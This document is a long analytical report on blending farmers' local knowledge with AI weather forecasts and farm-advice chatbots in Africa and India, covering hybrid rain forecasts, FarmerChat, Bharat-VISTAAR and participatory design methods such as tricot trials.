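The Wageningen project used this approach with data from Ghana and Guatemala. The inputs are the signs farmers saw and the weather model's forecast, and the target is whether the gauge recorded rain. One of the methods is a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each from a different sample of the days. A tree might first check whether the model gave more than a 60% chance of rain, and then whether most farmers saw ants. Each tree makes a prediction, and the forest's forecast is the one most trees make. Unlike the either-source rule, a random forest can learn to ignore a sign that appears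 as often before dry days as before wet ones.

The strongest results so far for any hybrid forecast come from northern Ghana. *Advancing Climate Services Through Hybrid Precipitation Forecasts That Integrate Indigenous Knowledge* (Sutanto, Bosdijk and colleagues, 2026) reports a Hanssen-Kuipers score of 0.79 for the hybrid, 0.50 for the scientific forecast and 0.37 for the farmers' forecast. The hybrid was right on 92% of days, the scientific forecast on 69% and the farmers on 65%.

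An earlier summary of the work, *Next-generation hybrid precipitation forecasts that integrate Indigenous knowledge* (Sutanto, Bosdijk and colleagues, 2025), reports that the hybrid improved accuracy by 23% over the scientific forecast and 33% over the local one. In the 2026 figures, the hybrid's accuracy is 23 percentage points higher than the scientific forecast's (a relative gain of 33%) and 27 points higher than the farmers' (a relative gain of 42%). The 2025 numbers therefore look like two ways of expressing the same gain over the scientific forecast, though they could also come from a different set of results, and the improvement is large in either case.

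The contribution of the farmers' signs to this improvement is harder to measure, because training on local rain measurements can improve a weather model's forecasts even without them. For example, if the model predicts light rain too often in June, the software can learn to discount those predictions. To find out what the signs add, researchers would have to train the same software on the model's forecasts alone and compare its score with the hybrid's. If that version scored 0.75, for instance, the signs would account for very little of the hybrid's lead.

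The choice of test days also affects the score. Rainy days come in runs, and the signs and forecasts on one day often resemble those of the day before. Software trained on a Monday and tested on the Tuesday can score well without having learned anything that will hold next year. Testing it on a whole rainy season left out of the training data would be much harder, and closer to real use, because farmers need forecasts for a new season.

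### ITIKI: drought forecasts by text message

ITIKI, the drought-forecasting system that stores farmers' signs with fuzzy logic, has been sending forecasts to farmers for longer than these hybrids have. The computer scientist Muthoni Masinde developed it. In Embu County, Kenya, it combines readings from weather sensors with signs such as dragonflies flying close to the ground, which people there say happens a week or two before the rains. Farmers get a text message in their own language with the expected start of the rains and whether they will be normal or below normal.

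Masinde (2012), in *ITIKI*, gives accuracies of 70% to 98% for forecasts from one day to four years ahead. These are the developer's own figures for the system's neural networks. A separate part of the system handles the farmers' signs, so the figures don't show whether the signs improved the forecasts. Accuracy also depends on how common drought is. If three seasons in ten are dry, a system that never predicts drought is right 70% of the time.

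For *ITIKI Performance Evaluation*, Satterwhite (2019) interviewed 62 registered users in 14 villages in Embu County about how they used the messages. Twelve did not know what ITIKI was. Of the 50 who did, 49 said it had helped them decide when to plant, and 38 had changed which crops or varieties they grew, often adding sorghum or green grams because these cope better with drought. Thirty-seven felt their yields had risen.

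That last figure is hard to interpret, because 29 of the 50 had harvested nothing in the most recent season. Some seem to have meant that they would have done even worse without ITIKI. Satterwhite also suspected that some were being polite. She could not compare yields before and after ITIKI because rainfall varied too much between seasons and farmers changed their crops and acreage too often. When she asked about income, only seven users reported any change.

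The sample probably overstated how familiar farmers were with ITIKI. Satterwhite chose only villages with at least 11 registered users, and dropped two of them after finding that none of the three farmers she reached there had heard of the system. In villages with an ITIKI "ambassador", a resident who signs people up and follows up with them, 3 of 32 registered users did not know the system, compared with 9 of 30 elsewhere.

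The ambassadors also helped when problems with the phone companies stopped ITIKI from sending any messages for the rains of October to December 2018. They kept talking to their neighbours about the local signs, so farmers in their villages still had some forecast, while farmers in the other villages had nothing from ITIKI.

Nobody in the evaluation checked the forecasts against actual rainfall. Doing so for seasonal forecasts would take a long time, because a forecast of when the rains will start can be tested only once a season, while daily forecasts can be tested a hundred times in a few months. CAN Tanzania (2025) describes local forecasters in four districts who predicted the March to May 2025 rains and then compared their predictions with the national agency's outlook at a workshop. This comparison is useful for planning, but one season can't show whose forecasts are more accurate.

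High figures for traditional seasonal forecasts need the same caution. The Star's *Traditional rainmakers to help met experts in predicting weather* (2025) mentions research in Ethiopia and Kenya in which traditional forecasts predicted the start of the rains "with 94 percent confidence" and the amount with 84% accuracy. Nobody can compare these percentages with the scores from Ghana without knowing how many seasons were tested and how many false alarms there were.

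### How far to trust the gains

The daily trials are better evidence, but they are small. In the DROP trial, the hybrid would have slightly outperformed the weather model if it had correctly forecast two more rainy days and given two fewer false alarms. A change that small would not erase the machine-learning hybrid's lead, but that result comes from only four rain gauges in one part of one country.

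Researchers in these trials mostly picked farmers who already used signs or had a reputation for doing so, and they trained the younger ones. The scores therefore don't reflect what an ordinary farmer could do alone. This matters less for a hybrid forecast, since a village needs only a handful of good observers and everyone else can receive the result by phone. But the service would depend on those few people reporting nearly every morning, and farmers in Bangladesh often skipped days, especially in the dry season.

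The farmers also gave no forecast when they saw no sign, and the researchers scored local forecasts only on days when the farmers made them. This makes the farmers look better than they would if they had to forecast every day, as a weather model does. The farmers seem to have noticed this. In the Bangladesh survey, 78% rated the scientific rain forecasts accurate or very accurate, compared with 54% for the local ones, although the two had almost the same score.

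Signs can also stop working. Elders told Warue and colleagues that the flowering of yellow-barked acacias used to signal the rains, but people had cut the trees down to make charcoal. One elder said of the remaining trees, "The trees flower but the rains may not come." MyJoyOnline's *AI4SD introduces indigenous AI-integrated weather forecasting system for farmers in Kwabeng* reports that illegal gold mining in Kwabeng, Ghana, has destroyed forest and made the old signs unreliable. The app there keeps learning from new forecasts and weather data, and it tells farmers how accurate their own forecasts were so that they can drop a sign that no longer works.

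Better weather models could also reduce the gain from adding farmers' signs. All of these trials used conventional forecasts, and the model behind DROP divides Africa into squares 30 kilometres wide. The two communities in the DROP trial are less than 10 kilometres apart and received the same forecast every day. Local signs have an advantage at that scale because a tropical storm can soak one village and miss the next. AI weather models have improved quickly since then, and if a model missed only two rainy days out of 47, farmers' signs would add little.

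Progress elsewhere may not carry over to northern Ghana, which has few weather stations. Siebring (2024), in *AI for rain forecast in Ghana*, noted that machine-learning models trained on satellite data often failed to capture the climate of the West African savanna. Those models are almost three years old. A new trial could run a current AI weather model with and without the farmers' signs for a full rainy season, with a rain gauge in every village. Even if the signs did not improve the forecasts, the farmers' daily rain measurements would still help correct the model, since the weather agency has no gauges nearby.

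## What have development programmes done in practice?

In the rain trials, small groups of farmers supplied part of the forecast, whereas large development programmes mostly deliver expert knowledge to farmers. Many of these programmes call their advice local because it is in a local language, but a service can answer in fluent Gikuyu without including any knowledge developed by Gikuyu-speaking farmers.

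A programme takes in local knowledge only if what one farmer knows can change the advice another farmer gets. This depends on who runs the programme, where its information comes from, and who can add to or correct that information.

### Digital Green's village videos

Digital Green has used technology to spread farming advice since 2008, on the principle that "the best information for a farmer comes from another farmer". In its videos, a farmer demonstrates a practice in the local language. Extension workers show the video to groups of people nearby, who often know the farmer. In Ethiopia alone, the organisation offers advice in more than 24 languages.

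The videos reached many people whom extension agents miss. According to Digital Green's *Designing gender-smart agricultural advisory services*, women make up over 43% of the farm workforce in developing countries but receive only 5% of the training and advice. Women were 70% of the 4.1 million farmers the videos had reached.

The videos featured local people, but the techniques they showed may have come from elsewhere. Birhanu Kansara and Zenu Mokona, a couple who farm in Sidama, Ethiopia, learned from the videos how to make compost, dig planting pits for avocado seedlings and graft improved varieties. Digital Green describes the methods they had learned from their parents as too limited to raise their income. For a family new to improved avocados, this outside knowledge is useful, and they may trust it more when it comes from a neighbour. But Digital Green doesn't mention the couple teaching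 anyone anything in return. Their trees had not yet given a full harvest, so the story can't show how much they gained.

Even so, a video leaves some room for local knowledge. A farmer who demonstrates a planting pit can use her own tools and mention that she digs it wider on clay, and the audience can disagree with her. However, *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) cites the cost of making good local videos and the need for human facilitators as reasons the method is hard to expand.

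### From videos to FarmerChat

Digital Green developed FarmerChat (originally written Farmer.Chat) to address that problem. Digital Green's *Farmer.CHAT* (2023) promotes the assistant as a way to make "vetted farmer knowledge" accessible, so experts helped decide from the start which farmer knowledge counted.

Singh and colleagues list what went into the knowledge base for dairy farming in Kenya: training manuals, a guide to climate-smart practices, a table of banned products, posters about housing cows, a working paper on gender, and papers on rural sociology. Judging by the titles, farmers wrote none of these, though the sociologists may have reported what farmers told them. The software can also transcribe and translate farming videos, including ones from YouTube, and add the text, so a practice that a farmer demonstrated on camera can get into the system.

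O'Reilly's *Generative AI for Farming* lists "local knowledge about what works" among FarmerChat's sources, alongside databases from governments, nonprofits and companies. Singh and colleagues also mention that the knowledge base covers local practices, and they describe its sources as expert-vetted. Neither account explains how a farmer would get her own practice accepted.

The Kenyan service opened in October 2023 and had 8,805 users in seven counties by the time of the 2024 paper. Some were government extension agents, and others were lead farmers, experienced growers who each pass advice on to 15 to 30 neighbours. A lead farmer can leave out a tip that she knows will fail on the local soil, but the chatbot will keep giving that tip to other users unless she reports the problem.

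In 2024, FarmerChat had about 15,000 users in four countries and had answered 300,000 questions, or 20 per user. By June 2026 it had 1.6 million users, more than a hundred times as many, and had given 8 million answers, or five per user. The average probably fell partly because the early users included extension agents and lead farmers, who asked questions on behalf of many people, and partly because some of the newer users had only just joined. The 2026 total must also include people who tried the service once or twice and stopped.

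### What a thumbs-down can tell the staff

Users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or with stars, flag it as incomplete or irrelevant, and add a comment. Singh and colleagues write that these ratings help determine which content to improve.

Suppose FarmerChat gives a woman who grows beans on waterlogged clay the sowing date from the county manual, and she presses thumbs-down. Staff learn that she disliked the answer but not why, since it could have been too long, in the wrong dialect or about the wrong crop. If she adds that early seed rots on her land and that she always waits two weeks, they have local knowledge. Somebody still has to read the comment, find out whether her neighbours do the same, and decide whether to change the advice for that valley.

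Questions that FarmerChat can't answer could be as useful as the complaints. Singh and colleagues report that it successfully answered over 75% of queries. Some of the rest were probably unclear or unrelated to farming. Others may concern crops and practices missing from the knowledge base, and staff could take those questions to experienced local farmers.

In 2025 the research company 60 Decibels found that 70% of farmers using Digital Green's FarmerChat said they had applied a recommendation within 30 days. This figure does not measure whether the advice helped, because it would include farmers who followed bad advice and lost money. 60 Decibels also found that 73% had never used a digital advisory service before, which suggests that FarmerChat reaches people whom earlier services missed. Digital Green also reports that farmers in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh got healthier soil and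 higher yields after switching to organic pest control, but it gives no figures.

### A one-way conversation

High, Singh and Nemes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, used FarmerChat as a case study of how farmers learn from AI. They classified learning partly by where the knowledge is produced, such as a research station or the farmers' own fields. They found that FarmerChat widens access to advice and makes it more personal, but "still leans towards individualised, one-way communication".

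They argue that its full potential depends on embedding it in social networks that farmers trust and letting farmers' experience feed back into it. They also want it to support double-loop learning, in which people question the assumptions behind a practice as well as adjusting it. A farmer whose beans rot might learn to sow later next year, which is single-loop learning. It becomes double-loop learning if she and her neighbours then ask why the county has one sowing date for every soil. A chatbot that answers one person at a time does little to start that discussion.

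Namita Singh, one of the three, was also the first author of Digital Green's 2024 paper. The criticism is more credible because it comes partly from inside the project, and she had no obvious reason to exaggerate FarmerChat's faults. In the 2024 paper, she and her co-authors complained that traditional extension tends to be top-down and gives farmers little say. High and colleagues' findings suggest that the chatbot inherited some of these problems.

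A central, vetted knowledge base could make the problem worse. Vetting is meant to prevent harmful advice, such as the chatbot's weedkiller recommendation that led a Chinese farmer to kill his sesame crop. But the reviewers are mostly agronomists and former extension officers, who can approve a manual far more easily than a practice from a village they have never visited. Digital Green's process for producing golden facts also rates traditional practices with mixed evidence below established science. If thousands of farmers come to rely on the same answers, fewer people may use or learn the practices that reviewers left out.

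That last step is a guess about the long run. Farmers still talk to one another after they get a phone, and a good answer about one pest may not change the rest of how they farm.

### Five services in Kenya and Bihar

FarmerChat was also one of the five services in the AIEP Initiative. Gates Foundation, GIZ and CLEAR Global's *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (2025) explains that the initiative was meant for women and for farmers with limited literacy or digital skills. Collis and colleagues report that four teams won places from more than 100 applications and that a fifth joined later.

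The other four were quite different organisations from Digital Green:

- International rice and maize research centres led dynAg, an app and telephone service in Bihar.
- DeHaat, an Indian farm-technology company, and the consultancy Dalberg built Tech4Her for women farmers and extension agents. They could use DeHaat's internal farming data.
- Viamo, which runs telephone information lines, worked in both Kenya and Bihar with the software firm Sahaj and two organisations that had their own networks of farmers.
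- The nonprofit Opportunity International built a WhatsApp service in Kenya with the software company Gooey.ai and DigiFarm, which belongs to the phone company Safaricom. It grew out of a version that 150 people had used in Malawi, and DigiFarm found the farming content.

The main criteria for choosing the teams included community orientation, user feedback and local representation, but not the use of farmers' own knowledge. Farmers tested the services, and their questions showed the teams what to cover, but the answers came mainly from institutional documents and the models' general knowledge.

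Most of the services translated a question into English and searched English documents. Viamo and Sahaj changed theirs to search Swahili documents as well, which could allow more local material to be included. A Kenyan farmers' group that writes down its planting rules in Swahili could have them added without an English version, though someone on the team would still have to accept them.

### What 800 farmers thought of the advice

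60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 farmers who had used the five services, 38% of them women. The headline result was a net promoter score of 60. To calculate this score, researchers ask people how likely they are to recommend a service, from 0 to 10. People who answer 9 or 10 are "promoters", and those who answer 6 or below are "detractors". The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors:

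net promoter score = % promoters − % detractors

If 70 people out of 100 are promoters, 20 answer 7 or 8, and 10 are detractors, the score is 70 − 10 = 60. A service with 60 promoters and no detractors would also score 60. The scale runs from −100 to 100.

The AIEP services scored well on this measure. In 60 Decibels' earlier surveys, digital services for farmers averaged 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya. The initiative is aimed at women, who gave higher scores than men.

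Farmers who would not recommend a service mostly complained that the information was incomplete or not relevant to them. Local knowledge might make it more relevant, such as by adding the sowing date that works in a farmer's valley. But some of the missing information could equally have been a pesticide dose or the price of seed, which a better manual or a market database would supply. To find out what was missing, researchers would have to ask dissatisfied farmers what they had wanted to know and who, if anyone, could have told them.

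Half of the farmers who had not applied the advice lacked the money or the inputs. Collis and colleagues conclude from this that the advice did not always suit farmers' circumstances and that the services need links to other services that ease these constraints. Older farmers may know of a cheaper substitute, such as manure for part of the fertiliser, but that doesn't help a family that has no manure either.

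The sample was better educated than most smallholders, with 30 per cent holding a university, polytechnic or other higher degree. A third of farmers found the information hard to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to, so a typical smallholder would probably find the services harder to follow than the survey respondents did. Collis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that several partners are preparing studies of yields and livelihoods, which the survey did not measure.

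In interviews, farmers often said they had passed the advice on to other farmers. Most of the mixing with local knowledge may happen in these conversations, which the service has no record of. For example, a farmer might repeat what the chatbot said about beans, and her neighbour might reply that it won't work on the low field.

### Bharat-VISTAAR

India's national service is more ambitious than any of these. It draws on the government's data portals and on what finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman called the "ICAR package on agricultural practices" in the 2026 Budget speech, as Firstpost reports. ICAR, the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, is the government's main farm research body. ICAR (2026) describes the service as a source of scientific guidance, weather advice, market information and best practices. The service plainly offers an expert's view of farming, in more languages and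 to more people than before.

The government allocated 1.5 billion rupees for the financial year 2026–27. That is about 11 rupees for each of the 140 million farmers it hopes to reach, a third of the 33 rupees that FarmerChat reportedly costs per farmer. States can add their own money, and the cost per farmer should fall as use grows. But 11 rupees per farmer would not pay for many visits to villages to record local knowledge.

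News On AIR's *Union Agriculture Minister to Launch AI-Based Farmer Platform ‘Bharat-VISTAAR’ in Jaipur* (2026) reports that the platform's first phase was to offer phone calls and a chatbot, with a mobile app to follow. By October 2026 the Ministry of Cooperation was promoting the platform's voice assistant, Bharati, to farmers, according to Indian Cooperative's *‘Bharati AI’ Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026).

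The service is now spreading to the states. Telangana announced its Telugu version on 12 November 2026. Farmers could already call the voice assistant on 155261, including from a basic phone, according to Andhrajyothy. The state's agriculture minister, Tummala Nageswara Rao, set a target of 15 to 21 days for launching a Telugu website and app, and 45 to 60 days for a WhatsApp chatbot.

Telangana also plans to add information on its own crops, weather and state schemes, which should make the answers more useful than national ones. But officials supply this information, as they would for a state manual. A village farmer who sows by a different sign would have to persuade a researcher or an official before the service could tell other farmers about it.

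The state of Kerala is building KATHIR, a platform that collects farm data. The World Bank reports that the platform has records of over 3 million farmers and crop maps covering more than 1.1 million hectares. The government uses satellite images and AI to estimate yields, count coconut trees and decide where to direct support. All this information describes the farmers and their land. It differs from the conclusions a farmer has drawn from thirty years of growing coconuts, which satellite images can't capture.

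In *Cultivating Intelligence* (2026), India's National Academy of Agricultural Research Management (NAARM) hopes that AI will turn farmers into "active contributors of critical ground-truth data". Farmers would report yellow leaves or a dry field, and a model or an expert would interpret the report. NAARM also warns that poorly designed systems could favour large agribusinesses or central authorities over smallholder communities. One way to reduce that risk would be to ask farmers what they think is causing the problems they report.

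Babu and Ramadugo (2026) found that the developers of another voice service in India needed accurate speech recognition, everyday local terms and natural conversation. They also recommend involving local experts and using farmers' feedback. Learning the local word for a pest requires contact with farmers and prevents the system from misunderstanding them. However, a system that understands local terms may still take its treatment recommendations entirely from a manual.

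### Listening to the radio

The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) has been trying to use AI to listen to farmers instead of advising them. Its *Listening at scale* (2026) presents local radio as a way to learn about farmers' concerns and speech technology as a way to increase women's participation in agricultural advice.

Women are a sensible group to start with because digital services can easily miss them. According to CGIAR, women in Kenya do most of the farm work but are 15 to 25% less likely than men to get digital climate advice. Fewer women than men own phones, data is expensive, and social norms affect who uses the technology. Radio needs no data plan, and a group of women can share one set.

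IFPRI developed Longa with Farm Radio International, a nonprofit that works with more than 1,000 radio stations and other radio partners across Africa. Longa is speech-recognition software for Luganda, spoken mainly in Uganda, and Bambara, spoken mainly in Mali. In a 2022 report listed by CGIAR, Eliot Jones-Garcia had already combined speech recognition, machine translation and corpus analysis (the study of words and topics that recur in a large body of text) to identify what farmers were asking for. With a transcript of every farming programme, an extension service could learn within a week, for example, that women in one district keep mentioning a new beetle.

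The transcripts still contain many mistakes. IFPRI reports that Longa improved on existing models by 10% for Luganda radio speech. If that means 10% fewer errors, software that got, for example, 40 of every 100 words wrong would now get 36 wrong. That may be accurate enough to count how often people mention beans, but it is a poor basis for recording somebody's instructions for planting them. IFPRI seems aware of the limits. One of its webinars aimed to give a more realistic account of what speech recognition can do for farm advice, including a comparison of general models with ones adapted to farming.

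Learning what worries farmers is also different from learning what they know. A woman who says on air that her beans are rotting reports a problem that an extension service can respond to. If she explains how long she waits after the rain to prevent this, she offers a solution. Software that sorts transcripts by topic could put both under "beans" and lose the solution. The recordings would contain local knowledge, but people would have to search for it and check it with the speaker before adding it to an advisory system.

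### Who can change the advice

The table compares the programmes. FarmerChat was part of the AIEP Initiative but has its own row because more is known about how it works.

| Programme | Who runs it | Main source of the advice | How a farmer's knowledge can get in | Who can correct it | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Green's videos | A nonprofit, with extension workers | Recommended practices, shown by local farmers | The farmer on screen can adapt the practice | The video's producers | Reach, and cost per change of practice |
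| FarmerChat | The same nonprofit, with technology partners | Expert-vetted documents and videos | Videos and written comments | Staff and expert reviewers | Questions answered, and how many users applied the advice |
| The other four AIEP services | Research centres, companies and nonprofits | Mostly institutional manuals and data | User tests and feedback | Each team's staff | Satisfaction, and reasons for not applying the advice |
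| Bharat-VISTAAR | The Indian government, with the states | ICAR and government data | Through a researcher or official who accepts it | Government bodies | Mainly launch targets so far |
| IFPRI's radio work | A research institute and a radio nonprofit | None; it gathers what farmers say | By speaking on the radio | Researchers who interpret the transcripts | Accuracy of the speech recognition |

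Bharat-VISTAAR and most of the AIEP services translate expert advice into local languages. This is worth doing because a Telugu-speaking farmer who has never met an extension agent gains a lot from a correct answer about a common pest, whoever discovered it. FarmerChat mostly does the same, but it could make more use of its videos and comments to bring in local knowledge. The radio project collects farmers' own words but does not yet turn them into advice.

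Farmers had more influence in some much smaller projects. DROP in northern Ghana and ITIKI in Kenya both use farmers' signs to forecast the weather, and editors on the Greek island of Kythera can change a harvest date themselves. Each of these systems covers one subject or one small place, so a few people can keep track of everything that goes into it. FarmerChat has over a million users on three continents, so it would need many groups of editors, each covering its own area.

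None of the programmes in the table is run by an Indigenous people or a farmers' organisation, although some farmers' groups helped with AIEP. Producers Direct, a network led by smallholders, tested Viamo's service with its members and contributed farming data. IFFCO Kisan, which belongs to a fertiliser company owned by Indian cooperatives, supported farmers in the field for dynAg, partly through a Bihar state programme that organises rural women into self-help groups. These organisations already have members in the villages, speak their languages and know which growers other people go to for advice. In AIEP they mainly brought farmers to a service that others had designed. A funder could also pay them to record their members' practices and edit the answers for their own districts. This would cost more than a user test, but people who can visit the fields would then correct the answers.

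## How can farmers take part in the design?

By the time farmers test an AI adviser, as they did in the AIEP Initiative, its developers have usually chosen its sources and decided which problems it should solve. In co-design, future users help make those decisions. In *Participatory design of digital innovation in agricultural research-for-development*, Steinke, Ortiz-Crespo and colleagues (2022) partly blame poor design for the weak adoption of digital farm tools, saying that developers often started from what the technology could do instead of what farmers needed.

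### From a survey to a veto

In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on an eight-rung ladder by how much power they give people. As *The Right to AI* (2025) explains, on the lowest rungs officials only try to educate or "cure" people. On the middle rungs people hear about a plan or give their opinions, but officials still decide. On the top rungs citizens share the power to decide or hold it themselves. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys and one-off consultations on the middle rungs.

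Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, use a shorter scale for AI projects, from consulting people to letting them own the design process. With surveys added at the bottom, it could apply to farm advisers like this:

| Degree | What farmers can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Report what they think of a finished service | The 60 Decibels survey of AIEP users |
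| Consult | Comment on a prototype | The AIEP teams' user tests |
| Include | Judge options that others have chosen | Ranking crop varieties that breeders picked |
| Collaborate | Help create the options | Inuit partners defining the categories for IKTRACE |
| Own | Decide what to build, or veto it | A growers' cooperative that runs its own adviser (hypothetical) |

A farmers' group with a veto can block a feature but may still have no way to get its own sowing rule into the system. Farmers can also veto a service informally, by no longer using it. In *Rethinking digital inclusion*, Jones-Garcia, Singaraju and colleagues argue that low uptake may reflect farmers' reasonable judgement that a tool isn't useful, so developers shouldn't treat it as a lack of trust to overcome with incentives. But developers learn of that judgement only after they have built the tool. Jones-Garcia and colleagues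 want farmers to help decide which problem a tool addresses and what kinds of knowledge it recognises.

AI research projects rarely let participants make fundamental design decisions. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 projects that used participatory methods. All of them let people influence the user interface, but only eight let them shape the system's purpose, and only eight let them influence the model. None let them decide against using AI. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

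*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) covers 131 projects, all with a documented way for people to influence decisions. Of these, 85 involved people in defining the problem and 72 in governance, but participation was rare in model training (16 projects) and model development (9). Because projects without such influence were excluded, the numbers don't show how common it is. The low participation in training and development may matter less for farm advisory systems, because most of them use a ready-made model. Farmers could gain more from a say over the knowledge base.

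### Workshops that start from a decision

A workshop can map how farmers get from a sign to a decision. Starting from the decision works best, since asking "What signs do you use?" tends to produce a list without conditions. In Umzimkulu, a facilitator might ask each farmer when she sowed maize last year, what she had seen by then, and what would have made her wait. The group writes each sign, condition and action on a card and puts the cards in order. The wild greens come first, then the spring rains, then the maize, with a separate branch for potatoes. A second group then looks for exceptions.

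The result is a set of conditional rules for the knowledge base and the questions an adviser should ask before applying them. The process takes the farmers a day of work and requires a facilitator who speaks their language. Neighbouring districts may need their own maps.

Workshops can also change how a system presents its advice. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes a startup that sells farmers machine-learning forecasts based on weather stations in their fields. The company held workshops on prototypes and gave a local farmer a seat on its advisory board. Its model produced probability maps that were more accurate than the sharp radar images farmers were used to, but farmers thought they looked worse. The company redesigned the maps as a compromise that stayed faithful to the model, and some farmers began to question their own practices.

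This is good evidence that farmers changed a product, though it doesn't show that they harvested more as a result. Larger farms gained most because they could afford to run the equipment. Three of Elmqvist's co-authors also work for Cordulus, a Danish weather company, so the account may not be entirely independent.

### Test questions from farmers

Farmers can also supply the questions that developers use to test a system. Interviewers working with Reza and colleagues asked smallholders in two districts of Bangladesh what question they would take to an extension officer. The interviews produced 300 questions, and the researchers collected 700 more from Facebook groups and a question-and-answer site.

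The hardest part was finding the correct answers. Many crops share symptoms, so an ordinary search of the 2,946 passages often returned one about the wrong crop. The researchers first narrowed the passages by crop, symptom and category, usually leaving 5 to 15. A researcher who knew the subject then chose the right one. An extension officer checked 69 of these choices.

The questions showed that the models still handled farmers' own wording poorly, which tidier tests had missed. Farmers supplied the questions, but all the answers came from government publications. If a farmer asked about a sowing sign that no manual mentions, this method would find no correct passage. Interviewers could fill some of these gaps by also asking what advice an experienced neighbour would give.

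### Paid annotators and community review

In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) paid local people in India to write questions for health chatbots and judge the answers. The procedure, from a project called Samiksha, would also suit farming. The researchers first interviewed five civil-society organisations about what people ask and what makes a good answer. Then 15 paid workers wrote questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, drawing on their own lives, and scored three models' answers on qualities such as clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy.

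Workers earned 10 rupees per question and 20 per evaluation. At those rates, 1,000 questions would cost 10,000 rupees, and scoring three models' answers to each would cost another 60,000. Recruitment, interviews and the researchers' time would be extra. A language model can score answers more cheaply, but in this project its scores clustered closely together. People were more sensitive to nuances of language, missing information and small factual differences.

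The workers were between 19 and 36 years old, all but one had been to university, and all regularly used chatbots. A farming project that recruited similar people would miss many of the older farmers who know the most about local signs.

A farmers' group could review answers before release. A coordinator might read out 20 draft answers to common local questions and have each farmer privately mark whether she would follow the advice. The group would then discuss the answers on which they disagreed. This would give developers a list of mistakes and exceptions, such as wet clay, where beans planted early rot. Developers would have to repeat the meetings as the advice changed, and the group couldn't check answers the model wrote afterwards.

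Developers more often give the job of approving drafts to professionals than to farmers. In the Ghanaian system that Li and colleagues describe, extension officers do it. The 36 farmers who tried the system at workshops answered a survey, which is near the bottom of the scale of participation.

### Three varieties on each farm

On-farm trials can produce new knowledge as well as record what farmers already know. In a tricot trial, short for "triadic comparison of technology options", each farmer compares three crop varieties. de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues (2024), in *The tricot approach*, describe the procedure:

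1. Breeders or an extension service choose the varieties and the traits to compare, such as yield and drought tolerance.
2. Software assigns three varieties to each farm, in combinations that connect all the varieties across the trial.
3. The farmer plants them in small plots on her own land. She doesn't know their names, so a variety's reputation can't influence her.
4. For each trait, she names the best and the worst. The remaining variety comes second.
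5. Field staff collect the rankings, a statistical model combines them, and the farmer learns the names.

The booklet uses pictures, so farmers who can't read can take part. One farmer's ranking is not very reliable, but many rankings together give useful results. For 12 varieties, de Sousa and colleagues recommend about 150 farms, which gives each variety about 37 readings (150 × 3 / 12).

The model estimates a "worth" for each variety. The chance that a variety comes first is its worth divided by the total worth of the three on that farm. If varieties A, B and C have worths of 3, 2 and 1, A comes first half the time (3/6). B then beats C two-thirds of the time, so the full ranking A, B, C has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The software finds the worths that best fit all the farmers' rankings, so it can compare varieties even if few farmers grew them side by side.

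In Rwanda, a tricot trial with 465 plots on 155 farms cost $1,517, while a conventional trial with 300 plots on 50 farms cost $1,829. A tricot plot provides less information because each farm compares only three varieties, so the researchers counted the 465 plots as 341. With this adjustment, the tricot trial cost $4.45 per plot, 27% less than the $6.10 for the conventional trial. Part of the saving came from smaller plots, which needed less seed.

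An AI adviser could use the results to recommend varieties for a particular place and climate. In Ghana, 1,268 farmers compared 17 sweet potato varieties, and one new variety did well in long, hot dry spells. One Acre Fund, a social enterprise with 1.5 million client farmers, already uses tricot to choose which varieties to promote.

Tricot has also affected official decisions. Nigeria released a new cowpea variety in 2022 after a trial with 320 farmers provided evidence of how it performed on farms. But tricot did not clearly lead more farmers to adopt new varieties. In Central America, 146 of 739 tricot participants (20%) were growing a variety from the trials three years later, compared with 74 of 394 farmers (19%) who had evaluated varieties in groups.

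The breeders still choose what to test. Farmers in Nigeria gained a little more control when researchers there adopted their proposal to plant their own preferred cassava beside the three test varieties for comparison. Tricot could also compare farming practices, such as sowing beans one, two or three weeks after the first heavy rain. However, farmers would know which plot was which, and their expectations could affect the rankings.

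### What farmers need to know about AI

Farmers can judge a cassava plant without training in statistics, but an AI system is harder to judge when they can't see its sources. *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter for farming communities* (Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia, 2026), which CGIAR published in May, argues that farmers need "critical AI literacy", though not coding skills, to take part in design. This means being able to ask where an answer comes from, whether the data is relevant to their farm, what the system assumes about the soil or rainfall, and whether the advice fits what their community knows.

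What farmers need to learn depends on the project. If a company adds an existing chatbot to a farming app, farmers can advise on when they would use it, how they would phrase their questions, which answers would mislead them, and when they would rather ask a person. To do this, they need to understand how the chatbot behaves, including that it may sound confident when it is wrong, and that its training data did not include data from their farms.

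If a company builds an adviser from local data, farmers can help decide what goes into it. They may define what counts as a healthy crop or a serious pest attack, look for gaps in the data, and choose how to measure success. To do this, they need to understand how data and tests shape a system. Many projects combine an existing model with their own collection of documents, so farmers working on them would need some of both kinds of knowledge.

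*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) supports part of the argument because it names being informed as a condition for meaningful participation, along with consent and agency. But Chigozie-Okwum and colleagues offer no trial in which farmers who learned about AI improved a system, and they state that co-design makes farm apps more reliable without comparing apps designed with and without farmers. Literacy lessons could also add to the demands on farmers' time. It may be quicker for developers to spend a week on farms than for farmers to learn how a language model works, and a farmer can point out a wrong sowing date without knowing anything about AI.

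### How CABI tested its chatbot

CABI, an international nonprofit that works on crop health, tested a prototype chatbot in late 2024. Its PlantwisePlus Blog describes one-day workshops in two Kenyan counties, Nakuru and Taita Taveta, with 40 participants in total, and one in Tamil Nadu, India, with 41. The chatbot drew on CABI's advice about bananas and tomatoes in Kenya and about bananas and rice in India.

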